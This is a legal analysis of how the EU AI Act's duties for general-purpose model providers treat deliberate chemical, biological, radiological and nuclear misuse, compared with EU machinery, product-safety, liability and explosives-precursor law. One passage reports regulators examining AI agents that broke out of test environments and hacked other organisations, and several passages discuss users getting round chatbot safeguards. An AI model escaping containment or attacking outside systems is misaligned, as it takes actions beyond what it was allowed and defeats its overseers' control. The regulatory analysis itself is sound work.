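# Deliberate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models

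## The EU rules, the models they cover and the terms they use

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern finished products that contain AI, but one chapter concerns the large models inside many of them. Companies that offer the most capable of these models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents first among these risks.

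Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear are abbreviated as CBRN. A chemical weapon poisons people, a biological weapon makes them ill with a microbe or a toxin, a radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a nuclear weapon causes one. The main worry about AI is that a model could help someone get such a weapon.

Deliberate misuse is an unusual product risk because it can occur when the product is working correctly. If someone who intends to poison people asks a chatbot a chemistry question, they may get the same correct answer as an honest student. There is no fault for an engineer to find and repair, as there would be in a toaster that shocks its owner. Criminal law can deal with the poisoner, but EU law also makes the company behind the model answer for the risk in advance, whether or not anyone is ever harmed.

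### Models, systems and providers

An AI model is the trained part of an AI product. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI "system". A chatbot is a system, and its underlying model may also be used in a coding tool, a search engine and many other companies' products.

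Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different products. The definition contains no number, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if it can generate language, or generate images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 of them. The range of a model's abilities can outweigh this figure, excluding a narrow model above it or including a broad one below it.

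The duties fall on a model's "provider". Article 3(3), reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A company can be a provider wherever it is based, so the term covers a Californian company with customers in Lyon. It also covers a company that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

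The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Most people who retrain a downloaded model, for good purposes or bad ones, use far less than that. The Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

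### Product-safety law in outline

The Act takes much of its vocabulary from EU product-safety law, whose basic idea is that manufacturers show a product is safe before selling it. The law sets requirements for products such as toys, lifts and machines. The manufacturer checks its product against them in a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside inspection body, and then puts the CE mark on it. Manufacturers can make the assessment easier by following a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

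The check starts from the product's intended purpose, which is the use the maker states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It then extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that one can predict from ordinary human behaviour. The AI Act defines both terms in Article 3(12) and (13) and applies them to AI systems. Neither definition mentions deliberate misuse by somebody who wants to cause harm, which is not obviously the same as foreseeable misuse.

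The Act follows the product-safety pattern closely for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain software for border control or law enforcement. Providers must meet the Act's requirements before they put these systems on the market. The Act's definitions of conformity assessment and CE marking refer only to AI systems, not to general-purpose models, and no authority has to approve a model before its release.

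Providers of general-purpose AI models have continuing duties. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* gives the current wording. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model presents systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce the systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against intruders. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

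### What makes a risk systemic

*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the full definition of systemic risk from Article 3(65). Such a risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products and users downstream of it.

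"Impact on the market" covers more than commercial effects in this definition. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, their fundamental rights, public security or society at large. A mass poisoning would qualify on several of those grounds. The definition does not require the model to be faulty. An accurate answer can satisfy every part of it, so a provider can be responsible for what a poisoner might do with a model that works as intended.

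The Act limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It defines these capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a would-be attacker could have found the same help in a textbook, it is hard to call the risk specific to an advanced model. Researchers measure the difference as uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they already have. If 10 in 100 people complete a task with the internet alone and 15 in 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a relative increase of 50%. How much that matters depends on the task, because Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The same uplift would be a greater concern for a step towards an epidemic than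 for petty fraud.

The definition is awkward because which models count as "most advanced" changes over time. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art evolves and as society adapts. A model at the frontier in 2025 may be well behind it two years later, but its answers would help a poisoner just as much. The rule can be defended on the grounds that an old model adds little risk once better ones are available, but only if the better ones would answer the poisoner. If they have strong safeguards and the old model has none, the old model may pose the greater risk.

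### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the European Commission's figure for general-purpose models. In 2024 the Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

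A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption in that notification by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply from then on. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

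Counting operations is a crude measure because it does not reflect subject matter. A model with a deep knowledge of microbiology reaches the threshold after the same number of operations as one with hardly any. The threshold also dates quickly, as the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk complained in July 2025, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest it, and look at measures of capability. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

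### The standing of the Code of Practice

Article 55 sets out the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in a few lines, without explaining how a provider should assess the risk of a chemical attack or when the provider has done enough. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a process that runs from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

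The Code's drafters call it "a voluntary tool". A provider that signs it, known as a signatory, can cite its adherence to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Such providers can use a European Commission channel to report how they intend to comply.

Following the Code is evidence of compliance, but it is not conclusive. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, as in product law. Until such a standard appears, providers can rely on the Code. But under recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". In principle, the Commission could accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find a breach of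 Article 55. Signing has nevertheless had practical advantages. The Commission undertook, for the first year, to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The dates that matter, as they stand in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the Commission's guidance, are these:

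| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for the two groups of high-risk AI systems |

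In July 2025 the Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three were on sale before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. Providers of newer models had no such grace period.

The 2026 amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set the dates for high-risk systems. The EU postponed those rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment made no substantive changes for CBRN misuse of general-purpose models. It did not change Articles 51, 53 and 55, the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65) or the 2027 deadline.

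It did change two related rules. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act, and instead publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy under the new Article 56(6). Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, and recital 41 cites Article 54(2), on the EU representatives of foreign providers, presumably by mistake for Article 55(2). These errors seem unlikely to matter, because the recital makes clear that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, also now has exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on a model from elsewhere in its own corporate group. This prevents a group from splitting the supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

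The amendment also adds a rule on a non-CBRN form of deliberate misuse. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a system whose provider never intended such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Under Recital 12, providers are expected to account for users who get round those safeguards. EU legislators can evidently write rules for AI systems that address malicious users, but they have left CBRN attacks using general-purpose models to the broad wording on systemic risk.

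The AI Office still prefers technical discussions with providers, but it can now demand information, test a model, require safeguards, impose fines or order a model off the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that full investigations could open that month or in January. Those cases concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, not CBRN misuse. They may depend on an exemption in Article 2(8) for research and testing before a model reaches the market.

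## Malicious users in ordinary product law: the Machinery Regulation and the General Product Safety Regulation

The AI Act takes the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" from older EU product law, where lawmakers already had to decide how far manufacturers must consider malicious users. The two most relevant regulations date from 2023. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*) covers power tools and industrial machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive that has the same definition of misuse. The General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*) covers consumer products and fills the gaps left by more specific laws. It has applied since 13 December 2024.

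These rules can apply to AI directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) treat apps and other software, including chatbots, as products, and bring the safety risks of low-risk AI products under the General Product Safety Regulation. A company that offers a chatbot to European consumers therefore has a general duty to make sure it is safe, except where a more specific law covers the risk.

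### How machinery makers plan for misuse

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as a use that is not intended in the instructions but which "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer has to plan for such misuse even if the instructions forbid it, so if people predictably stand on the lid of a machine, telling them not to in the manual is not enough.

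Manufacturers must account for misuse from the start of the design process. They first set the limits of the machine, which cover its intended use and any foreseeable misuse. Within those limits they list the hazards, estimate how severe and how probable each injury is, and decide which risks to reduce. They must remove hazards by design where they can, then add protection such as guards against those that remain, and only then warn users about any risks still left.

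Annex III also requires manufacturers to build machines so as to "prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk". Read literally, this duty might seem to extend to attackers, because attacking somebody with a machine is abnormal and risky.

### A careless cut, a missing guard and an assault

Suppose a tired user of a circular saw looks away while cutting and lets a hand drift towards the blade. This mistake is predictable, so the manufacturer has to design for it, for example by fitting a guard over the blade. Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires, among other things, that foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations and that a dangerous function starts only when somebody deliberately operates a control. A trigger that needs a deliberate pull protects a user who stumbles, but it does not stop someone from pulling it on purpose.

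The design rules also anticipate a user who deliberately takes the guard off because it gets in the way of an awkward cut. This user knows what the guard is for and only wants to finish the job. If a machine has to run without its guard for certain tasks, its mode selector must disable every other mode and let the dangerous parts move only in conditions of reduced risk and while the operator keeps acting on the control.

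CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, discuss this kind of behaviour in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021). They say foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, provided that the user acts in good faith. Manufacturers must therefore plan for people who ignore the instructions on purpose, but the good-faith condition excludes people who want to injure someone.

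Finally, suppose that a user attacks a neighbour with the saw during a quarrel. The saw injures the neighbour by cutting, which is what it was designed to do, and it is hard to imagine a guard that would prevent the attack and still leave the saw usable.

The law cannot convincingly treat the assault as unforeseeable. Attacks with saws are rare, but police forces deal with stabbings every year, and any large maker of kitchen knives can predict that some of its knives will be used in them. If predictability were the whole test, the knife maker would have to design against stabbing.

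### What the word "lawful" excludes

Under Recital 69 of the Machinery Regulation, authorities should treat a machine as failing the safety requirements only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The word "lawful" excludes assault, sabotage and other crimes committed with a machine, however common they are. On this reading, the saw's maker does not have to design against the attack on the neighbour.

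The neighbour's lawyer could argue that the definition of misuse in Annex III, read together with the duty to prevent abnormal use, covers assault, but the argument seems weak. In its favour, the definition does not contain the word "lawful", and a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create a rule by itself. But Recital 69 addresses this question directly, and hardly any machine that cuts or crushes could pass the test if its maker had to make it useless to an attacker.

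The word "lawful" is harder to apply when an employee removes a machine's guard, because doing so may well break workplace safety rules. If "lawful" excluded all rule-breaking, manufacturers could ignore one of the most familiar ways machines injure people. EU legislators are very unlikely to have meant that, since Annex III contains detailed requirements for machines that run without their guards.

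CEN and CENELEC put more weight on good faith. They use "abuse" for misuse in bad faith, where somebody knowingly acts unlawfully or sets out to do something beyond reasonable use. Manufacturers and standards writers do not need to take abuse into account, except in some fields such as security. The document is not binding and offers common understandings instead of legal definitions. It also does not fully resolve the case of the employee who removes a guard, since that employee may know that the rules forbid it. Still, the difference between someone doing a job and someone intending harm explains the results better than legality alone does.

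### The test for consumer products

Under the General Product Safety Regulation, companies may sell only safe products. A product is safe if, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", it presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Any remaining risk must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers. The Regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable", and the test does not contain the word "lawful".

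Most of what a company must check concerns honest mistakes. It has to consider children, older people and people with disabilities, the warnings on the packaging, and whether a non-food product looks enough like food for a child to swallow it. Intent to harm appears only in a provision on cybersecurity.

A kitchen knife's passing this test can be explained in two ways. We can read an unwritten "lawful" into the word "foreseeable", by analogy with the Machinery Regulation. Or we can accept that stabbings are foreseeable and rely on the phrase about minimum risks, since any knife that can cut food can also cut a person, and the risk is therefore inseparable from the use.

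Both explanations lead to the same result for the knife, but they could lead to different results for software. If the general rules don't cover criminal use, a chatbot's maker has no duty under them to consider poisoners. If criminal risks are acceptable only when they are inseparable from a product's use, the maker has to show that they are. A chatbot can refuse some dangerous questions and still be useful to nearly everyone, whereas a knife blunted for safety would not be. Those refusals would, however, also affect some chemists with legitimate questions.

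The first explanation is closer to how EU authorities have usually approached product safety, and the second is arguably closer to the text. Either way, the general rules would be a weak basis for a duty about chemical or biological attacks. They protect "consumers", apply only where more specific law leaves a gap, and use assessment methods that are much better suited to accidents than to deliberate mass killings.

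### How authorities score a product's risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) gives the most detailed account of such a method. The Commission wrote it for national authorities under the directive that preceded the General Product Safety Regulation. An assessor first imagines an "injury scenario", usually in three steps: a product has a defect or leads to a dangerous situation, an accident follows, and the accident injures somebody. The assessor then assigns each step a probability and multiplies the probabilities. If a hammer head has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during its lifetime, and a broken piece has a 1 in 10 chance of hitting the user, the probability of both is 1 in 100. Further steps, such as the piece hitting an eye, lower the probability further.

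The result falls into one of eight probability bands, and the injury into one of four severity classes. A table combines the two into a risk level of low, medium, high or serious. If a product has several scenarios, the highest risk among them is normally the product's risk.

The method requires assessors to consider uses that the manufacturer did not intend, because warnings do not always work. They must also consider bystanders, such as a person hit in the eye by a splinter from a chain saw. The method therefore does not exclude the neighbour in the assault example merely because somebody else was holding the saw. The assault is still difficult to fit into the method, because the steps describe an accident.

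An assessor could still force an assault into the scheme. If one saw in ten million were ever used to attack someone, the scenario would fall into the lowest probability band, below one in a million. It would be given very little weight even though the victim might die, and that weighting seems about right for saws.

This method would be poorly suited to assessing help with a biological weapon. The probability for any one user would be minute, as it is for the saw, but the number of victims could be enormous, and the severity scale doesn't account for that. Its top class runs from permanent disability of more than about 10% to death, so one death and ten thousand deaths would receive the same score. The Machinery Regulation does make the number of people affected a criterion when the Commission decides which types of machine need a stricter conformity assessment, but even there the number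 concerns people at risk from the machine's intended use or foreseeable misuse.

### Attacks on a product

EU product law deals with malice in one fairly new respect. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect people from injury caused by outsiders tampering with internet-connected machines. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also record interventions in its software, legitimate or not, so that investigators can later see what happened.

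The General Product Safety Regulation has a shorter provision in Article 6(1)(g). When the nature of a product requires it, an assessment must cover the cybersecurity features that protect the product against outside influences, "including malicious third parties", if such an influence could affect its safety. The regulation's recitals mention someone hacking a product or changing its characteristics.

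In both regulations, the malicious person makes the product itself dangerous. A hacker who starts a connected saw while its owner is changing the blade has made the saw unsafe. But when someone assaults a neighbour with a saw, the saw is no more dangerous than when it left the factory. Recital 25 of the Machinery Regulation reflects this distinction, as manufacturers are expected to take only proportionate measures "limited to the protection of the safety of the product".

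| What happens | Does anyone mean harm? | Does the saw work as designed? | Must the maker design against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tired user cuts carelessly | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user removes the guard to finish a job | No | Not fully, because the guard is gone | Yes |
| An outsider hacks a connected saw and starts it | Yes | No | Yes, in proportion to the risk |
| A user attacks a neighbour | Yes | Yes | No, on the reading in recital 69 |

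The provision on control systems also shows that EU law can treat malice as "reasonably foreseeable", so criminal behaviour is not unforeseeable by definition. Leaving assault out is therefore a choice about who should be responsible for it. The choice makes sense because the maker of a saw can usually do something about a weak password but very little about a quarrel between neighbours, and the criminal law already punishes the attacker.

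Both reasons are weaker for a general-purpose AI model. Its provider can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, at least while it runs the model on its own computers. Punishing a poisoner afterwards is also a poor remedy if thousands of people have died.

Some misuse involves attacking a product and then using it to harm someone. A person might disable a saw's safety device to hurt someone, or get round an AI model's safeguards to obtain help with a poison. Breaking the safeguard resembles the hacking that the 2023 regulations cover, but the harm comes from the product's remaining capability, which works as its designers intended. The regulations' wording also fits such cases poorly. The references to "third parties" and outside influences suggest someone other than the user, but the person who gets round a chatbot's safeguards is normally the user. The machinery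 rule on "intentional corruption" of software is not limited to outsiders, but it protects the software and data on which a machine's compliance depends, and a cleverly worded question need not change either.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Compensation for injured people comes under a separate law, the Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires.

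Misuse matters first in deciding whether a product is defective. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, and the Directive's recitals extend this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Their examples are a machine operator's lapse of concentration and the behaviour of groups such as children. A saw with a guard too flimsy to protect a tired user may therefore be defective, even if a careful user would have been safe. The injured person's own fault can then reduce the compensation or rule it out.

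Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when that act and a defect together cause the damage. If a hacker exploits a security hole in a connected saw and the blade injures the saw's owner, the manufacturer cannot deduct the hacker's share from the owner's compensation. It may try to recover money from the hacker, if the hacker can be found.

This rule does not help the neighbour in the assault example, whose claim is against the attacker. It prevents a manufacturer from avoiding liability for a defect by blaming a criminal, but criminal use does not itself make a product defective. The saw offered all the safety that people can expect of a saw, so the claim against its maker fails before third parties become relevant.

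Someone injured in an attack that a chatbot had helped to plan would have the same problem, but there might be a way round it. A product can be defective because it lacks safety that EU law requires, so the victim could argue that a model without the safeguards that Article 55 of the AI Act requires is defective. The provider could reply that Article 55 is a duty to manage risks and does not set a level of safety for a product. It could also argue that the harm came from the information in an answer, since the Directive's recitals exclude information as such from the meaning of "product". The victim would respond that the complaint concerns the software that produced the answer. Courts have not had to choose between these arguments, because the new rules do not cover products already on the market by 9 December 2026.

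### Laser pointers and fertiliser

High-power laser pointers look like a case in which EU safety law restricts a product because people use it against others, rather than leaving attackers to other laws. People have aimed them at pilots and drivers, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision 2014/59/EU* (2014) sets the safety requirements that European standards for consumer laser products must meet. The Commission revisited the list of standards, including those for lasers, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/2406* (2024).

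Laser pointers are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because accidents are reason enough to limit the power of the beam. A beam that can injure a stranger's eye can also injure its owner's, or that of a child who finds the pointer. The limit incidentally makes the pointer less useful to an attacker, but it does not prevent all misuse. A beam too weak to injure an eye can still dazzle a pilot at a critical moment, so a limit that prevents eye injuries would not remove the danger to aircraft.

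Ammonium nitrate is a better counterexample. It is a common fertiliser that terrorists have used in bombs. For about a decade, the EU restricted its supply to the general public under REACH, the main EU law on chemical safety, because of concerns about both accidental explosions and crime. Farmers could still buy it. So EU safety law has restricted a working product partly because of what malicious buyers might do with it.

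When legislators adopted Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on explosives precursors, meaning chemicals that people can misuse to make explosives, they moved the restriction on public access to ammonium nitrate out of REACH and into the new law. EU law therefore tends strongly to keep safety law separate from laws against attackers, with at least one exception that legislators later removed.

### Separate laws on access to weapons and precursors

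The Machinery Regulation does not apply to weapons, including firearms. According to Recital 16, this avoids legislating twice on products already covered by Directive (EU) 2021/555, which controls who may acquire and possess firearms. For the types that need a permit, a buyer must have good cause and must not be likely to endanger themselves or others. Selling a rifle to a particular person can therefore be illegal even if the rifle has no defects, whereas household appliances such as toasters are not regulated this way.

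The law on explosives precursors applies a similar idea to chemicals with ordinary uses. Members of the public may not buy the most restricted ones, although a country can license some purchases. To help prevent bomb-making, sellers must check that a buyer is entitled to the product and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, even when the product has no defect.

The precursor rules are the closest EU law on ordinary goods comes to the AI Act's duty on CBRN misuse. Both require a business that sells something useful to look out for the rare customer who wants it for an attack. But the precursor rules depend on a sale, at which the seller can ask for identification and turn the buyer away. A chatbot provider may have millions of users it never meets, and has to judge them largely by what they type. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and cannot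 retrieve the copies.

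## The AI Act's two tests: foreseeable misuse of AI systems and systemic risk from models

The AI Act covers harmful uses of AI in two separate sets of rules. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, follow product law. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and considers how people might foreseeably use it in other ways. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models focus on large-scale harm and leave out the intended purpose. A poisoner's question to a chatbot fits the model rules much better, although the articles on models do not mention poisons or weapons.

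### Misuse of high-risk systems

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse to include misuse that results from interaction with other systems as well as from human behaviour (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). Article 9 applies that definition to risk management for high-risk systems. The provider first identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It then estimates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keeps the assessment up to date throughout the system's life. It must reduce the risks in the same order as a machinery maker, starting with design and ending with information for users, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

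Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants to help recruiters draw up a shortlist. A busy recruiter may let it make the final choice, or use its scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss. Both uses depart from the software's intended purpose and are easy to predict, so the provider has to consider them.

A manager who deliberately uses the software to keep out older applicants is a harder case, because that is illegal discrimination. Recital 65 of the AI Act nearly repeats the phrase in the Machinery Regulation's recital on foreseeable use, but omits the word "lawful". The omission may be accidental, and a provider could argue that legislators who borrow a term from product law also borrow its usual limits. But Article 9 protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and it would be strange if a provider could ignore deliberate discrimination because it is illegal.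 The AI Act's definition therefore probably covers at least some intentional wrongdoing.

Article 9's foreseeable-misuse test does little about CBRN misuse, because it applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Answering chemistry questions is not on the list. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another way a general chatbot might qualify. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. Article 9 could then apply to the chatbot from December 2027. But it would be odd for a provider's duty to consider chemical misuse to depend on whether it had excluded unrelated uses,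 such as marking exams.

Article 9 is also weaker on misuse than it looks. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 9(2)(d) also requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which concerns intended use. Foreseeable misuse appears only in point (b), which covers estimating risks. This is probably a drafting error, since estimating a risk achieves little if nobody has to reduce it.

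The clearest reference to malice in the high-risk rules is in Article 15(5), which requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the system behaves. Like the rule on hacked machines, this protects the system from attackers. Someone who plans a poisoning with an ordinary chatbot account is a user of the system and may not need to attack it.

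### From predictable behaviour to foreseeable effects

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to conduct adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attacks on the model, and to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". These risks may stem from the model's development, release or use.

| | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
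|---|---|---|
| Main provisions | Articles 3(13) and 9 | Articles 3(65) and 55(1)(a) and (b) |
| Starting point | The system's intended purpose | The capabilities of the most advanced models |
| What the provider must foresee | How people may depart from that purpose | Negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Scale of harm | Harm to one person can be enough | A significant impact on the EU market, from a risk that can spread at scale |
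| Testing | Against measures suited to the intended purpose | Includes adversarial testing |

Neither "intended purpose" nor "reasonably foreseeable misuse" appears in the provisions on models. A general-purpose model has no single purpose for people to depart from. If a provider describes its model as a tool for answering questions, a question about making a poison arguably falls within that purpose, so a test for misuse would not cover it.

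In the definition of systemic risk, the words "reasonably foreseeable" apply to effects instead of behaviour. A provider with millions of users cannot predict which of them is a poisoner, but it doesn't have to if it can foresee that the model's answers might contribute to a mass poisoning. It would also be hard to read the word "lawful" into this test, because the test describes effects on the public without specifying who causes them.

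The requirement for adversarial testing also suggests that the Act covers deliberate misuse. A model provider has to get someone to behave like a hostile user and see what the model does, which would be a strange method for a law concerned only with honest mistakes. But adversarial testing can also reveal accidental failures, so the requirement does not prove that the Act covers every kind of malicious use.

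The Act does not define the "sources" of systemic risk. A model's knowledge of a dangerous subject is an obvious one. Others probably include the tools the model can operate and the way its provider releases it, since a safeguard that works on the provider's own computers may be easy to remove from a downloaded copy. The word "development" means the duty can begin before the model has any users. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) illustrates the difference between system and model risks with a system that evaluates job candidates. The system is high-risk because employers use it in hiring, while the model underneath may pose systemic risks during training, as it acquires new capabilities.

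### When is CBRN misuse a systemic risk?

Article 3(65) describes a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is still uncertain whether a risk has to meet all three conditions.

The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe three ways to read it. If it refers to a whole category of risk, such as bioterrorism, the definition would exclude many serious risks because older models present them too. If it refers to any capability that advanced models have, such as writing text, the definition would cover a very wide range of problems, including large-scale discrimination. They would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the law points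 to a reading between these two, in which the risk must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with less advanced ones.

Their example is CBRN misuse. An older model may give an attacker some help, and the risk becomes systemic if a frontier model gives significantly more. This fits the Act's definition of risk, which allows for degrees. In their July 2025 statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the Code's drafters similarly wanted the Commission to state clearly that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

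On this reading, the duty to reduce CBRN risks depends partly on evidence of how much a model helps would-be attackers. If a new model helped them no more than last year's models did, the risk would not count as systemic, even if those models were already dangerous. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the Act. The provider would still have to test the model, because it cannot know how much the model helps until somebody has measured it.

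Hacker and colleagues also argue that a model can be among the most advanced and still present no systemic risk, for instance because it has near-perfect guardrails. That seems circular for CBRN misuse, because guardrails are one of the main ways to reduce the risk, and a provider released from Article 55 for having them could then remove them.

Article 3(65) requires that a systemic risk can spread "across the value chain". A model's knowledge of chemistry can spread this way because it is available in every product that developers build on the model, unless they or the provider block it. A provider might object that a single poisoning isn't such a risk, because one person who gets help from one chatbot doesn't start a chain of other harms. That objection relies on the usual meaning of systemic risk in finance, where one failure sets off others, as when a bank's collapse brings down its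 creditors.

The Digital Services Act also requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks". In *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, Palumbo argues that a 2025 EU judgment, in a case Amazon brought against the Commission, treats these as large-scale risks to society and rejects the comparison with financial regulation. A mass poisoning would easily fit that description. The AI Act has its own definition with extra conditions, so the judgment does not settle what the term means there, but it weakens the objection based on finance.

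A major CBRN attack should easily meet the condition about the EU market. Hacker and colleagues worry that a narrow, commercial reading of "Union market" could exclude harms such as discrimination, whose economic effects are hard to trace. But an epidemic or a chemical attack on a city would disrupt trade and travel as well as kill people, so it would probably meet the condition even under that reading.

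### What the recitals add

According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to risks from "potential intentional misuse" and to CBRN risks. The recital's example of a CBRN risk is that "barriers to entry can be lowered, including for weapons development". It also mentions the design, acquisition and use of weapons, so helping someone obtain a weapon counts as well as helping them make one. Lowering a barrier in this sense is close to the idea of uplift.

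Recital 110 lists several conditions that affect the size of a systemic risk, including misuse, access to tools, how the provider distributes the model and the potential to remove guardrails. These are the best indication of what Article 55 means by "sources". The passage on CBRN risks is cautiously worded: it reports that others have identified a need for attention, without stating outright that CBRN misuse is a systemic risk. The recital's opening sentence is more direct and includes foreseeable "serious consequences to public health and safety" among the systemic risks that models could pose.

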